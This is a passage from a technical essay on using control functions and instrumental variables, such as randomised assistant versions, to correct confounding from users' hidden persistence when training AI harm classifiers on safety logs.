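This works when the first stage has the form X = h(Z, η), where η is the user's hidden tendency to push, h always increases with η, and assignment to versions is independent of η. Within one version, a reply is less detailed than another exactly when its user has a lower η, so the reply's rank among that version's replies is the user's rank among all users. In the worked example, F(X | Z) is the normal distribution function applied to X − Z, so it contains the same information as the ordinary residual.

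The method requires a single hidden disturbance that moves X in the same direction under every version. A version that became more guarded under pressure would reverse that direction. Its most persistent users would get some of its least detailed replies, so they would rank near the bottom for that version but near the top for others. Matching replies by rank would then pair its most persistent users with the least persistent users of another version.

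It is also easy to imagine a second disturbance. Some users accept whatever level of detail the version offers, while others keep going until they have what they came for, so a change in the default affects them differently. (If everyone offset the default by the same fraction, only the first-stage slope would change, and the method would still work.) To represent this, let

X = V + (1 + W)Z

where W is independent of the other variables and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The first-stage residual is now V + WZ. At Z = 0 it equals V, so a residual of 1 means that V is 1. At Z = 2, half the residual's variance comes from W, and a residual of 1 implies an average V of only 0.5. Ranks have the same problem, since a reply at the 84th percentile implies an average V of 1 at Z = 0 but about 0.7 at Z = 2.

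Kasy (2011), in *Identification in Triangular Systems Using Control Functions*, proved that when the effect of the instrument varies between people in this way, in general no control function that is invertible in the instrument makes X independent of the hidden factors in the outcome. He concluded that the necessary assumptions seem hard to justify in most applications. This objection is serious even for a safety log with randomised versions, because randomisation does not make users respond in the same way.

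The damage depends on f0. In this example f0 is a straight line, and regressing Y on X and the first-stage residual still gives a coefficient of exactly 1 on X, although the coefficient on the residual falls from 1 to 0.8. The coefficient on X stays correct because the linear method is equivalent to two-stage least squares, which requires only that Z and U are uncorrelated. If a developer fits a flexible curve for f0, that condition is no longer enough.

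A residual also works poorly when X has only a few possible values. Suppose X records whether a reply contains instructions, as 30% of one version's replies do and 60% of another's. The residuals are 0.7 and −0.3 under the first version and 0.4 and −0.6 under the second. Anyone who sees the residual can tell which version produced it, so it can't be independent of Z. Imbens and Wooldridge describe corrections for a yes-or-no input, but these depend on a correct model of the input's whole distribution given Z. Using a graded measure of detail as X avoids the problem.

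### The residual as a test

If V is unrelated to U, its coefficient in the second stage should be zero, so the ordinary t-test on that coefficient is also a test for hidden confounding. In the worked example, a log of 100 conversations would typically give a t-statistic of about 7, well above the usual threshold of about 2. Errors in the first stage affect the second only in proportion to this coefficient, so they don't matter if it is zero, and the usual test is valid in large samples without adjustment. Imbens and Wooldridge recommend a robust version of the test if the noise is larger for some conversations than for others.

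A single coefficient can miss confounding that affects the slope. Suppose labellers who see a persistent user don't add a fixed penalty but treat each extra unit of detail as worse:

Y = X + 0.5VX + e

Averaged over all users, the response to detail is still X, but an uncorrected classifier would learn X + X²/4, because the most detailed replies tend to come from persistent users. A linear regression of Y on X and V gives V a coefficient of zero, so the test does not detect the confounding. Imbens and Wooldridge's remedy is to add the product of V and X to the regression and test the coefficients on V and the product together. The severity of a reply probably depends on the combination of who asked for it and how detailed it is, so a safety team should include the product from the start.

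The test also takes the instrument for granted. Suppose there is no hidden confounder, but labellers can see which version wrote the reply and are harsher on the detailed ones, so that Y = X + 0.5Z + e. Since Z = X − V, this is the same as

Y = 1.5X − 0.5V + e

The test will reject, and the "corrected" slope will be 1.5. The true slope is 1 and the uncorrected regression would have given 1.25, so the correction doubles the error. Two problems can also cancel in the coefficient on V. If V and Z each add one point per unit to the grade, then Y = X + V + Z + e = 2X + e, so the coefficient on V is zero and the estimated slope is twice the true one.

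The developer can infer from a clear result on V that something other than X connects the first stage to the label. This could be a hidden confounder or a bad instrument, so someone still has to find out what the labellers could see.

### Overfitting the first stage

With a handful of assistant versions, E[X | Z] is the average detail for each version. But if Z is a long list of settings, or the first stage also includes many recorded features of the conversation, the developer may want to use a flexible machine-learning model. Such a model can overfit the training data, and the more it overfits, the less the second step corrects the slope. If it memorises the data completely, its prediction for each conversation is that conversation's own X, every residual is zero, and the second step gives the uncorrected slope of 1.5.

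Cross-fitting prevents this by computing each conversation's residual with a model that was not trained on it. The analyst splits the log into, say, five parts, trains the first stage on four, computes residuals only for the fifth, and repeats this for each part.

Cross-fitting doesn't make the first stage accurate, however. Suppose the model predicts X by copying it from the conversation with the closest value of Z in the other parts of the log. The residual is then the user's V minus another user's V, which is a noisy measure of the user's V. The noise leaves some of the confounding uncorrected, so in a very large log the slope on X would be about 1.33, still a third too high. Averaging X over the five closest conversations would reduce the slope to 1.14, and averaging over a hundred would reduce it to 1.01.

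Yang and Kimoto (2026), in *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables*, combine cross-fitting with a second correction. They adjust the second-step equations so that small first-stage errors, including errors in the generated conditioning variables, cancel out to a first approximation. They prove that, with this adjustment and a first stage that improves fast enough as the sample grows, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value in large samples. In their simulations, the estimate had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But their theory covers models with a small number of main parameters, so it applies more directly to a slope on detail than to a large neural classifier.

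### Standard errors for both steps

Standard software treats V as data in the second regression, but V is an estimate. In the worked example with 10,000 conversations, the software would report a standard error of about 0.010 for the coefficient on X, while the correct figure is about 0.014. A nominal 95% confidence interval would therefore contain the true slope only about 83% of the time. More data doesn't fix this, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate.

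The simplest solution is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a random sample of conversations from the log, with replacement and of the same size as the original, runs both steps on it, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the resulting coefficients is the standard error. The analyst must rerun the first stage each time, since holding the residuals fixed would repeat the original mistake. If one user contributed many conversations, the analyst should sample users instead and include all of each sampled user's conversations, because conversations from the same user share a hidden factor. The blog Healthcare Economist lists two alternatives from a later paper by Terza: a simulation method by Krinsky and Robb and a formula from large-sample theory.

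Precision also depends on how strongly Z moves X. If the first stage were X = 0.1Z + V, X and V would have a correlation of 0.995, and it would be very hard to separate their effects. With 10,000 conversations, the correct standard error would rise from 0.014 to 0.14, and bringing it back to 0.014 would take a million conversations. Han (2019) studied such weak instruments in the model of Newey and colleagues, where the analyst has to separate two curves instead of two coefficients. Small random changes to an assistant may therefore be too weak to use even in a very large log, while changes big enough to help might alter what users see more than a safety team would like.

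## Yes-or-no labels and averaging over the residual

Most harm labels are yes or no, so the straight-line model in the worked example doesn't suit them. For a detailed enough reply, it would predict a probability above 1. Classifiers avoid this by passing a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. With numerical grades, a developer could estimate the coefficient on the residual V and then drop the V term for deployment. The straight-line model still gave the right average at each level of detail because V averages zero, but dropping the V term from a model with an S-shaped curve does not give the right average.

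### A probit with the residual in it

Suppose the labellers in the example stop giving grades and instead mark a reply as harmful whenever its grade would have been above zero:

Y = 1 when X + V + e > 0

As before, the detail X is the version's default Z plus the user's push V, and Z, V and e are independent standard normal variables. For a reply with detail x and a user with push v, the chance of a harm label is Φ(x + v), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. This is a probit model. Most classifiers use the similar logistic curve, which makes the formulas messier but doesn't change the procedure.

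In *Limited information estimators and exogeneity tests for simultaneous probit models*, Rivers and Vuong (1988) proposed estimating such a model with the same two steps, but with a probit in place of the second regression. In the example, a probit fitted to a large log would have coefficients of 1 on both X and the residual. The residual's coefficient can again be used to test for hidden confounding, and Rivers and Vuong showed that in large samples their simple tests detect slight confounding as well as the classical tests do.

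A probit measures coefficients relative to the noise, so their size depends on whether V is counted as noise. With V in the model, the remaining noise is e, which has a standard deviation of 1, and the coefficient on X is 1. If V is counted as noise, the total is V + e, which has a standard deviation of √2, and the coefficient on X becomes 1/√2, or 0.71. Imbens and Wooldridge give the general conversion, dividing by √(1 + θ²τ²), where θ is the residual's coefficient and τ² is its variance. The coefficient of 1 describes how the label responds to detail for a user whose V is known, and 0.71 describes the response in the population as a whole.

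### The average structural function

For a reply with x = 1, the chance of a harm label is Φ(1), or 0.841, if the user has V = 0. It is 0.977 if V = 1 and 0.5 if V = −1, and these two average 0.739, which is below 0.841. The curve flattens as it approaches 1, so raising V from 0 to 1 adds only 14 percentage points, while lowering it to −1 removes 34. Setting V to zero therefore gives the correct chance for a user who pushes an average amount, but not the average chance over users.

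Blundell and Powell (2003), in *Endogeneity in nonparametric and semiparametric regression models*, argued for making that average a central object of study. They called it the average structural function:

ASF(x) = ∫ P(Y = 1 | X = x, V = v) dF(v)

F is the distribution of V in the whole population, not only among replies with detail x. The function therefore gives the share of replies that would be labeled harmful if every conversation in the log had received a reply with detail x.

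To estimate it, the developer fixes x, puts each logged conversation's residual into the fitted probit, and averages the resulting probabilities. This works whether or not V is normally distributed. The developer can also estimate the curve from the data instead of using the probit's. In *Endogeneity in Semiparametric Binary Response Models*, Blundell and Powell (2004) did this to study how income affects whether people take part in the labour market. They still needed a continuous X and a first stage in which X is a function of Z plus V, with V independent of Z.

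In the running example there is an exact formula for every prediction. If V is normal with mean m and variance s², then x + V + e is normal with mean x + m and variance s² + 1, so it is above zero with probability

Φ((x + m) / √(s² + 1))

The predictions differ only in the distribution they use for V. An uncorrected classifier uses the distribution among logged replies with the same x. Z and V have equal variances, so at x = 1 half the detail comes from the user on average, which makes m = 0.5 and s² = 0.5. If the platform later makes its versions more varied, raising the standard deviation of Z to 3 and its variance to 9, the user accounts for only a tenth of the detail on average, and V at x = 1 has mean 0.1 and variance 0.9.

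| Prediction at x = 1 | Mean of V | Variance of V | Chance of a harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected classifier | 0.5 | 0.5 | Φ(1.5/√1.5) = 0.890 |
| V set to zero | 0 | 0 | Φ(1) = 0.841 |
| Average structural function | 0 | 1 | Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 |
| True rate when Z has a standard deviation of 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Φ(1.1/√1.9) = 0.788 |

After this change, the average structural function is about 3 points too low and the uncorrected classifier is 10 points too high. The more Z varies, the less a reply's detail reveals about its user, and the closer the true rate gets to 0.760. But if nothing changes, the true rate stays at 0.890 and the average structural function is 13 points too low. Similarly, Gnecco and colleagues point out that if a regression predictor will only be used on the training distribution, ordinary least squares is optimal and any correction adds error.

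### Thresholds and rankings

The uncorrected classifier predicts Φ(1.22x), and the average structural function is Φ(0.71x). Both rise with x and equal 0.5 at x = 0, so they rank replies in the same order and give the same replies a better-than-even chance of a harm label.

They disagree at any other threshold. Suppose the platform sends a reply for review when the chance of a harm label is at least 0.8. Since Φ(0.84) = 0.8, the uncorrected classifier reaches the threshold at x = 0.84/1.22 = 0.69, and the average structural function reaches it at x = 0.84/0.71 = 1.19. In the training log, 31% of replies are above the first cut-off and 20% are above the second.

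With the more varied versions, the right cut-off would be 1.05. The uncorrected classifier, with its cut-off of 0.69, would send too many replies for review, because replies at 0.69 would get a harm label only 71% of the time. The corrected classifier, with its cut-off of 1.19, would send slightly too few, because replies at 1.19 would get a harm label 83% of the time. If the versions had stayed as they were, 0.69 would have been the right cut-off, and the corrected classifier would have missed the 11% of replies between 0.69 and 1.19, whose harm rates run from 80% to 93%.

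The uncorrected classifier and the average structural function agree at 0.5 because the example is symmetric, with half of all replies harmful. Real harms are much rarer. If a reply needed a grade above 2 to be labelled harmful, about 21% of replies would get that label. The uncorrected classifier would then reach 0.5 at x = 1.33, and the average structural function at x = 2, so a team that flags replies more likely than not to be harmful would flag different replies depending on which one it used.

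If the classifier has a single feature, its scores already put the replies in the right order, so the developer can collect a modest number of fresh labels and recalibrate the scores without an instrument. With several features, recalibration may not be enough, because confounding can distort their relative weights.

Suppose the label also depends on a second feature, W, which records how dangerous the topic is and is unrelated to Z, V and e:

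Y = 1 when X + W + V + e > 0

The two features matter equally, but an uncorrected classifier gives X 1.5 times the weight of W because X also carries information about the user's push. For example, reply A has X = 1 and W = 0, and reply B has X = 0 and W = 1.2. The uncorrected classifier gives A 0.890 and B 0.836, while the average structural function reverses the order, giving A 0.760 and B 0.802. With the more varied versions, the true rates would be 0.788 and 0.808, so B should come first. Recalibrating a single score could not fix this, because it would change the two replies' scores but not their order. The order may matter more than the probabilities to a team that can review only the top of a queue.

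### Interactions and noisy features

If labellers respond to detail differently depending on who asked for it, the probit also needs the product of X and V. Imbens and Wooldridge show that the coefficient on X can then be a poor guide to the average. Suppose that

P(Y = 1 | X = x, V = v) = Φ(2 + 0.2x + xv)

The coefficient on x is positive, but the chance of a harm label, averaged over users, falls from 0.977 at x = 0 to Φ(2.4/√5), or 0.858, at x = 2. Extra detail makes the label depend more on the user, and since almost every reply was already getting a harm label, most of the change is downwards. A developer should therefore plot the average structural function rather than infer a feature's effect from its coefficient. Imbens and Wooldridge are comfortable adding such terms to the probit without deriving them from a deeper model, although they concede that some economists will find this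 disturbing.

Noise in X causes a different problem. A platform would probably have another model score each reply for detail, and that model makes mistakes. The first-stage residual then contains both the user's hidden tendencies and the scoring model's errors, as Evdokimov, Kalnina and Zeleneev (2023) point out in *Marginal Effects for Probit and Tobit with Endogeneity*. An average over users should include the tendencies but not the errors, and the data can't fully separate them.

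Suppose there is no confounding, so the label depends only on the true detail plus e, but the scorer adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the residuals gives 0.760 at x = 1, while the true response to one unit of detail is Φ(1), or 0.841. A team that used the averaged curve to choose a default level of detail would underestimate the effect of raising it. The problem is less serious for a classifier that receives only the scorer's output, because the same errors will occur in deployment.

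Evdokimov and colleagues derive bounds on the effect instead of a single estimate. They applied the method to survey data on 753 married women to estimate how the rest of a household's income affects the chance that the woman works. The bounds were narrow, from −1.5 to −1.4 percentage points for each extra thousand of income. But the confidence interval, which had barely excluded zero before they allowed for measurement error, now barely included it.

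### Common support

The average at x uses the chance of a harm label for every kind of user, including users who rarely or never get a reply with that much detail. The *common-support condition* requires every value of V in the population to also occur among replies with detail x. If it fails, the average includes probabilities that the log has no data on.

The running example meets the condition, but only barely at high levels of detail. Half of all users have a V below zero, but they receive only 1.7% of replies at x = 3, because only a version with a default above 3 would give them such a reply. In a log of 10,000 conversations, about 60 replies would be within 0.1 of x = 3, and about one of those would come from a user with V below zero, so that one reply would have to represent half of all users.

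A platform with only two versions can't meet the condition. With the earlier defaults of −1 and 1, a reply with x = 1 has a V of either 2 or 0. From a very large log, we could learn that the chance of a harm label is 0.999 when V = 2 and 0.841 when V = 0, but the log would contain no replies at this level of detail from users with other values of V. Since V is continuous, almost all users have other values, so without further assumptions the average over V could be anything from 0 to 1.

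Imbens and Newey derive bounds for cases where common support fails. Rough bounds follow from assuming that, for the same reply, a more persistent user is at least as likely to get a harm label. These are the resulting bounds on the probabilities at x = 1.

| Users | Share of population | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| V below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.841 |
| V between 0 and 2 | 47.7% | 0.841 | 0.999 |
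| V above 2 | 2.3% | 0.999 | 1 |

Weighting each row by its share gives an average between 0.42 and 0.92. The true value, 0.760, is inside this range, but so are the uncorrected classifier's prediction and the prediction with V set to zero. The range would be narrower if we also assumed that more detail never lowers the chance of a harm label.

A single number requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Newey and Stouli (2018) prove in *Control Variables, Discrete Instruments, and Identification of Structural Functions* that a two-valued instrument can be enough if, at each x, the sum inside the probit is a straight line in V, because two points determine a line. At x = 1, the observed probabilities of 0.841 and 0.999 correspond to sums of 1 at V = 0 and 3 at V = 2, so the line is 1 + V. Averaging Φ(1 + V) over the population gives 0.760 again. The line's height and slope can change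 with x in complicated ways. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that the sum is a straight line in x and allow it to be a flexible curve in V.

The answer is right here because the relationship with V in the example is in fact a straight line. Checking that would take a third version, to give a third point at the same x. Newey and Stouli also tested how much a coarse instrument matters in practice, using British data on how household spending on food and leisure varies with total spending. They replaced their instrument, exact income, with progressively broader income bands, and the estimates changed little until the bands were very broad. This is encouraging, but food budgets probably change more smoothly than harm labels, which may jump once a reply contains enough information to act on.

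The control function also relies on an assumed first-stage model. *Single equation endogenous binary response models* examines what can be learned if the analyst keeps the instrument but drops that model. A wide set of answers then usually fits the data, and the set can split into separate pieces when the instrument is weak. For this reason, the paper calls the control function's ability to pick out a single answer "fragile".

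A further difficulty is that a yes-or-no X doesn't determine V exactly. If a reply contains instructions whenever the user pushes past some limit set by the version, then seeing instructions shows only that V was above the limit. *Set-Valued Control Functions* (2024) works with the whole set of values that V could have instead of choosing one. The Stata commands in Stringham's *Control-function linear and probit models in Stata* (2025) use a single number in place of V. They accept yes-or-no inputs and counts as well as continuous ones, and they adjust the standard errors, but the developer still has to justify using that number.

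### Predicting with or without the instrument

At deployment, a developer can compute V = X − Z and predict Φ(x + v) for each conversation if the platform still records which version wrote each reply. Otherwise, only the average structural function is available.

A reply with x = 1 has a 16% chance of a harm label if it came from a version with a default of 3, because the user must have been asking for less. The chance is 84% if the default was 1 and 99.9% if it was −1, but the average structural function gives 76% in every case. Over the whole training log, with a cut-off of 0.5, a classifier that uses only X predicts 83% of labels correctly, and one that also uses V predicts 87%. The second classifier's probabilities also stay correct when the versions become more varied, because Φ(x + v) doesn't depend on how common each version is.

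Z doesn't have to keep varying, either. Suppose the platform ends the experiment and gives everyone the version with a default of zero. All detail then comes from the user, so V equals X and the true chance of a harm label at x = 1 is Φ(2), or 0.977. A classifier that uses V gets this right. The average structural function gives 0.760, which is further off than the uncorrected estimate of 0.890. Keeping the version in the record is therefore much better than averaging for a platform that plans to settle on one version.

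Stata's terminology can cause confusion because the option named "asf" returns a probability conditional on the first-stage errors, according to Stata's *ivprobit postestimation*. This is the prediction that uses V. Stata's *cfprobit postestimation* describes the newer command's predictions as also conditional on the control functions. To get the average at a given x, the developer still has to hold x fixed and average these predictions over the residuals in the log.

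Using V also requires the first stage to stay accurate. If a model update adds one unit of detail to every version's replies, each computed residual will be one unit too high. A reply with x = 1 from the version whose default was 1 before the update will seem to come from an average user and get a prediction of 0.841, when the user held back and the true chance is 0.5. The developer can re-estimate the first stage on new traffic without new labels, since it involves only X and Z. But if the extra unit came from users pushing harder, re-estimating would remove a real change in V and make the predictions too low. X and Z look the same in both cases, so the developer has to find out whether the assistant or its users changed.

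It is also unclear whether V should influence the decision at all. If the labellers' harshness towards persistent users is labelling error, a classifier that uses V will predict the labels more accurately by reproducing that error, whereas the average structural function would at least treat identical replies the same.

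## What could serve as an instrument in a safety log

The worked example had a good instrument because the platform assigned assistant versions at random. In a real log, the developer has to find one among the recorded variables. A candidate must meet three conditions: *relevance* to the text, *independence* of the hidden confounder and no *direct effect* on the label. The developer can measure relevance from the log, but the other two conditions depend on how the variation in the candidate arose and what the labellers saw.

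Which instruments are available also depends on whether X is the assistant's reply or the user's prompt. A developer can randomise replies, but can only encourage users to word their prompts differently.

### The cost of a small direct effect

Suppose that users mostly get the detail they want whatever the default, so one extra unit of default detail Z adds only 0.2 units to a reply's detail X. Suppose also that labellers can see which version wrote the reply, and add 0.1 points to its severity grade for each unit of Z, whatever the reply contains:

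X = 0.2Z + V

Y = X + 0.1Z + U

When Z rises by one unit, the average grade rises by 0.3 points, of which 0.2 comes from the extra detail and 0.1 is the direct effect of Z. The method attributes all 0.3 points to the 0.2 units of detail, so it estimates a slope of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The true slope is 1, so the error is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. In general, the error is γ/π, where γ is the direct effect and π is the effect of Z on X.

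The correction is still worthwhile only if the confounding was strong enough. If each unit of pushing by the user adds one point to the grade, as in the original example, the uncorrected slope is off by 0.98 and the correction roughly halves the error. If each unit adds only 0.2 points, the uncorrected slope is off by 0.21 and the correction more than doubles the error.

A failure of independence biases the estimate in the same way. If users with a higher Z have a U that is 0.1 points higher per unit of Z, the error is again 0.5. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) gives a general formula that multiplies both kinds of violation by a factor that depends on the instrument's strength.

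### Weak instruments

A weak instrument barely changes the text, so π is close to zero. This increases the standard error, because Z and U correlate slightly by chance in any finite log and the method divides that chance correlation by π. With 10,000 conversations and the U of the worked example, lowering π from 0.2 to 0.01 raises the standard error from 0.07 to 1.4, which is larger than the effect the developer wants to measure.

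The usual diagnostic is the first-stage F-statistic, which compares how much of X the instrument explains with how much it would explain by chance. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that F should exceed 10. In this example F is about Nπ², where N is the number of conversations, so an instrument with π = 0.2 reaches 10 with about 250 conversations.

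The ordinary F-statistic assumes the noise is equally large in every conversation, which is unlikely in a safety log. For uneven noise, *Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (2025) describes the effective F-statistic of Montiel Olea and Pflueger as the current recommended test. It has its own critical values, which replace the threshold of 10. In an application to 11 countries, the effective F-statistic fell below a conservative critical value for seven of them, even though two estimators gave similar answers. A low value is therefore a warning but doesn't prove the estimate is wrong.

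The *Statistician's guide* recommends tests that are valid whether the instrument is weak or strong, and advises against checking F first and then running an ordinary test. One such test, the Anderson–Rubin test, takes a proposed slope b, computes Y − bX for every conversation, and checks whether the result still varies with Z. The slopes for which it doesn't detectably vary form a confidence interval, which becomes very wide if Z hardly moves X.

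With one instrument and one endogenous input, a weak instrument may be less of a problem than is commonly thought. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) argues that conventional t-tests work well in typical economic applications unless the confounding is extraordinarily strong, because the standard errors grow as the first stage weakens. A weak instrument therefore usually produces an appropriately wide interval. If the instrument affects the outcome directly, however, the interval stays narrow but is centered on the wrong value.

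Direct effects are therefore the bigger worry in a large log. With a million conversations and a π of 0.02, F is about 400, but a direct effect of 0.01 still shifts the slope by 0.5. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports a simulation with a direct effect of 0.05 and a target F of 100 at every sample size. The bias rose from 0.05 with 100 observations to 0.40 with 10,000, because a smaller π gives the same F in a larger sample. Within a single log, π is fixed, so adding data doesn't change the bias. With only one instrument, neither the F-statistic nor the standard test, which compares several instruments, can detect a direct effect.

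### Why a severe rater is not an instrument

Rater severity is not a valid instrument, even though it is recorded, strongly related to the label, and random when platforms assign raters at random, as they often do. An instrument has to change the text (X) and affect the label (Y) only through that change. A harsher rater changes the label directly and can't change the text, which was written before the rater saw it.

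*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a label can change while the text stays the same. The study applied eight automated evaluators to identical replies from models under attack. On one set of 520 replies from Llama 3, one evaluator counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%. Lowering one evaluator's cut-off from 5, the maximum score, to 3 raised the success rate from 1.3% to 4.6%.

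In the formula, γ is large and π is zero, but the estimated π will not be exactly zero. If one standard deviation of severity adds a full point to the grade, and chance gives severity an apparent effect of 0.014 on detail, the estimated slope will be off by about 70. Most developers would notice such an absurd result, and F would be around 1. The mistake is harder to see when the platform sends difficult material to its strictest reviewers. Severity then correlates with the text, and F may be very high, but only because the platform no longer assigns material at random.

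The idea probably comes from studies of courts, where economists use randomly assigned judges to estimate how a prison sentence affects a defendant's later life. The judge's severity changes the sentence, which is the input. An equivalent study on a platform would estimate how a warning affects a user's later messages, using the severity of the reviewer who issued it as the instrument. Randomly assigned reviewers who decide which texts get labelled are useful for a different correction. In a harm classifier, the developer can include the rater's identity as an ordinary input, which removes some noise from the labels.

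### Randomising the assistant's replies

Randomly assigning the model version or system prompt guarantees that it is independent of hidden confounders at the moment of assignment, and either can change the text a great deal. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, randomly assigned models and prompting strategies in conversations with 76,977 British adults. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Using a two-stage regression across all the randomised conditions, they estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

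The outcome there was a change of opinion, but a harm classifier could use the same design. It would face the same difficulty, because a prompt changes several things at once. The instruction to use facts also lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. If X were only the number of claims and labellers penalised false ones, the prompt would have a direct effect on the label through accuracy. So X has to include every feature that the prompt changes and the labeller cares about.

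The log also needs the exact model version. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 percentage points respectively. A log that recorded both as "GPT-4o" would lose that variation. Dropout matters too, because it happens after assignment. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left before giving a final answer, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Replacing the missing answers with participants' original opinions left the main results intact, but a commercial product could lose far more users when it gives them a worse version.

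If a log covers only a few model versions, Z takes too few values to estimate a free-form curve. A steering vector can supply more, because its strength can take any value. It is a pattern that developers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used five strengths to vary how much Llama 3.1 70B tried to form a relationship with the user. In a check with 297 people, this behaviour rose linearly with the strength, while coherence barely declined. Users' instructions also override a steering vector less easily than they override a prompt, so its effect should vary less from user to user.

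Kirk and colleagues kept each person on the same setting for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions increased users' attachment and made them slightly more comfortable disclosing personal information. If a safety log used such long assignments, later prompts would also differ between groups. Those prompts could directly influence a labeller who saw them, even if X contained only the reply. Randomising each conversation separately would limit this problem.

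Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, looks like a less promising instrument. Raising it makes replies more varied but may barely change how detailed they are on average, and the first stage requires a change in that average. If temperature changes only the spread, it also violates the assumption that the first stage is additive.

In a single exchange, though, the randomness of sampling may make an instrument unnecessary. The model responds only to what it receives, so a user's hidden purpose can influence the reply only through the prompt and other recorded context. Two replies to the same prompt from the same model then differ only by chance. Jin and Syrgkanis rely on this assumption and point out that it fails in longer conversations, where the user's follow-up messages help to shape the output. (Users' own choice of model doesn't qualify as an instrument,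 since it is itself confounded.)

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests assigning response templates at random to constrain a reply's format independently of its content. He proposes this as an instrument for estimating how a reply's quality affects people's preferences, separately from surface features such as length and bullet points. But a template that changes only the format doesn't change the quality, so it would instead be a good instrument for measuring how much format sways labellers.

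### Nudging the user's prompts

An app can randomise its suggested questions, its autocomplete or the example text in an empty message box. These experiments satisfy independence, but users can ignore the suggestions, and someone with a fixed harmful purpose probably will. The first stage would then depend mostly on people who were unsure what to type.

When few users follow an app's suggested wording, the estimate is more biased by any direct effect of the suggestion, such as a reviewer being lenient because the wording came from the app. *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023) simulates a case where 15% of units respond to the instrument, but assignment also raises the outcome by 0.20 for the other 85%. The instrumental-variable method attributes this increase to the 15%, so the estimate is too high by 0.85 × 0.20/0.15, or about 1.1. Concentrating the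 analysis on groups with more responders reduced the bias. A platform could do the same by focusing on new users, if they follow suggestions more often.

Changing the model can also change what people type. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator, without telling them which one they had. People randomly assigned DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than those of people assigned the older DALL-E 2, and the gap grew over successive attempts.

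This makes model version a relevant instrument for prompts, but it usually also affects the outcome directly. Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts. Of a total improvement of 0.0164 in similarity to the target picture, 0.0084 came from the better model and 0.0079 from the better prompts. An analyst who used model version as an instrument for prompts would credit the prompts with the whole improvement, about twice their contribution. The same error would occur in a safety log if labellers judged the prompt and reply together, but the model's effect on the reply would not cause this error if they saw only the prompt.

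Red-teaming offers much more control, because a developer can assign the task. Kirk and colleagues did something similar when they randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Assigning topics to attackers would strongly affect their prompts, but the topic can also change the standard used to judge the replies. Wan and colleagues' labelling rule counted any reply with steps for a weapon or a hack as a success, even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to cause harm. Two equally detailed replies on different topics could therefore get different labels.

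A safer design would record the topic as an ordinary input and, within each topic, randomise something narrower, such as whether the attacker should ask for a general explanation or exact steps. People who don't know the assignment should do the labelling, since attackers may judge success against the task they were given. Attackers need to be free to decline upsetting tasks, and the developer should record who declined. Even then, the relation between U and V among paid attackers may not hold for ordinary users.

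### Variation that nobody randomised

Without an experiment, a developer may look for events that changed the text for reasons unrelated to the users.

| Source | Relevance | Independence | Direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage that moves users to a backup model | Good if the backup writes differently | Doubtful, because outages may come at busy times and impatient users leave | Likely if users rate replies and the service is slow |
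| Staggered rollout | Good if the new version writes differently | Good if the order is random, poor if volunteers or paying customers go first | Possible if the release also changes the interface or the labelling rules |
| Calendar time | Usually good over months | Poor over months, better for a few days around an unannounced change | Likely over months, as labelling rules and staff change |
| Country or platform | Strong | Poor, because people in different places use the assistant for different purposes | Likely if separate teams label the texts |

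A rollout in random order is an experiment, and it is the only entry in the table that a developer could use as an instrument with little justification. Country and platform are better used as ordinary inputs. Ganguli and colleagues treated platform this way in their red-team study, controlling for whether a worker came from Mechanical Turk or Upwork.

If an instrument is doubtful, the developer can report a range for the slope. If the instrument's direct effect is at most 0.02 in either direction and π is 0.2, the slope can be off by at most 0.1. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) derives such ranges for much more general models, in which the instrument may push different people in different directions. The paper applies the method to how other people influence cinema-going, with weather as a possibly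 imperfect instrument. Calendar time in a safety log calls for the same caution, but the developer still has to decide how large a violation is plausible.

### Anthropic's red-team data

The data that Ganguli and colleagues released are a rare public example of harm ratings with a randomised model. There were four types of model, each in three sizes:

- a plain language model
- a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless
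- a rejection-sampling model, which generated 16 replies and showed the two that an automatic scorer considered least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to get good scores from the same scorer

Ganguli and colleagues assigned models to attackers at random and didn't tell them which one they had. The model is therefore a candidate for the instrument Z, with the conversation as X and the attacker's rating of their own success as Y. Confounding is plausible because the attacker picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so the conversation partly reflects the attacker's aims even when the model and opening prompt are the same.

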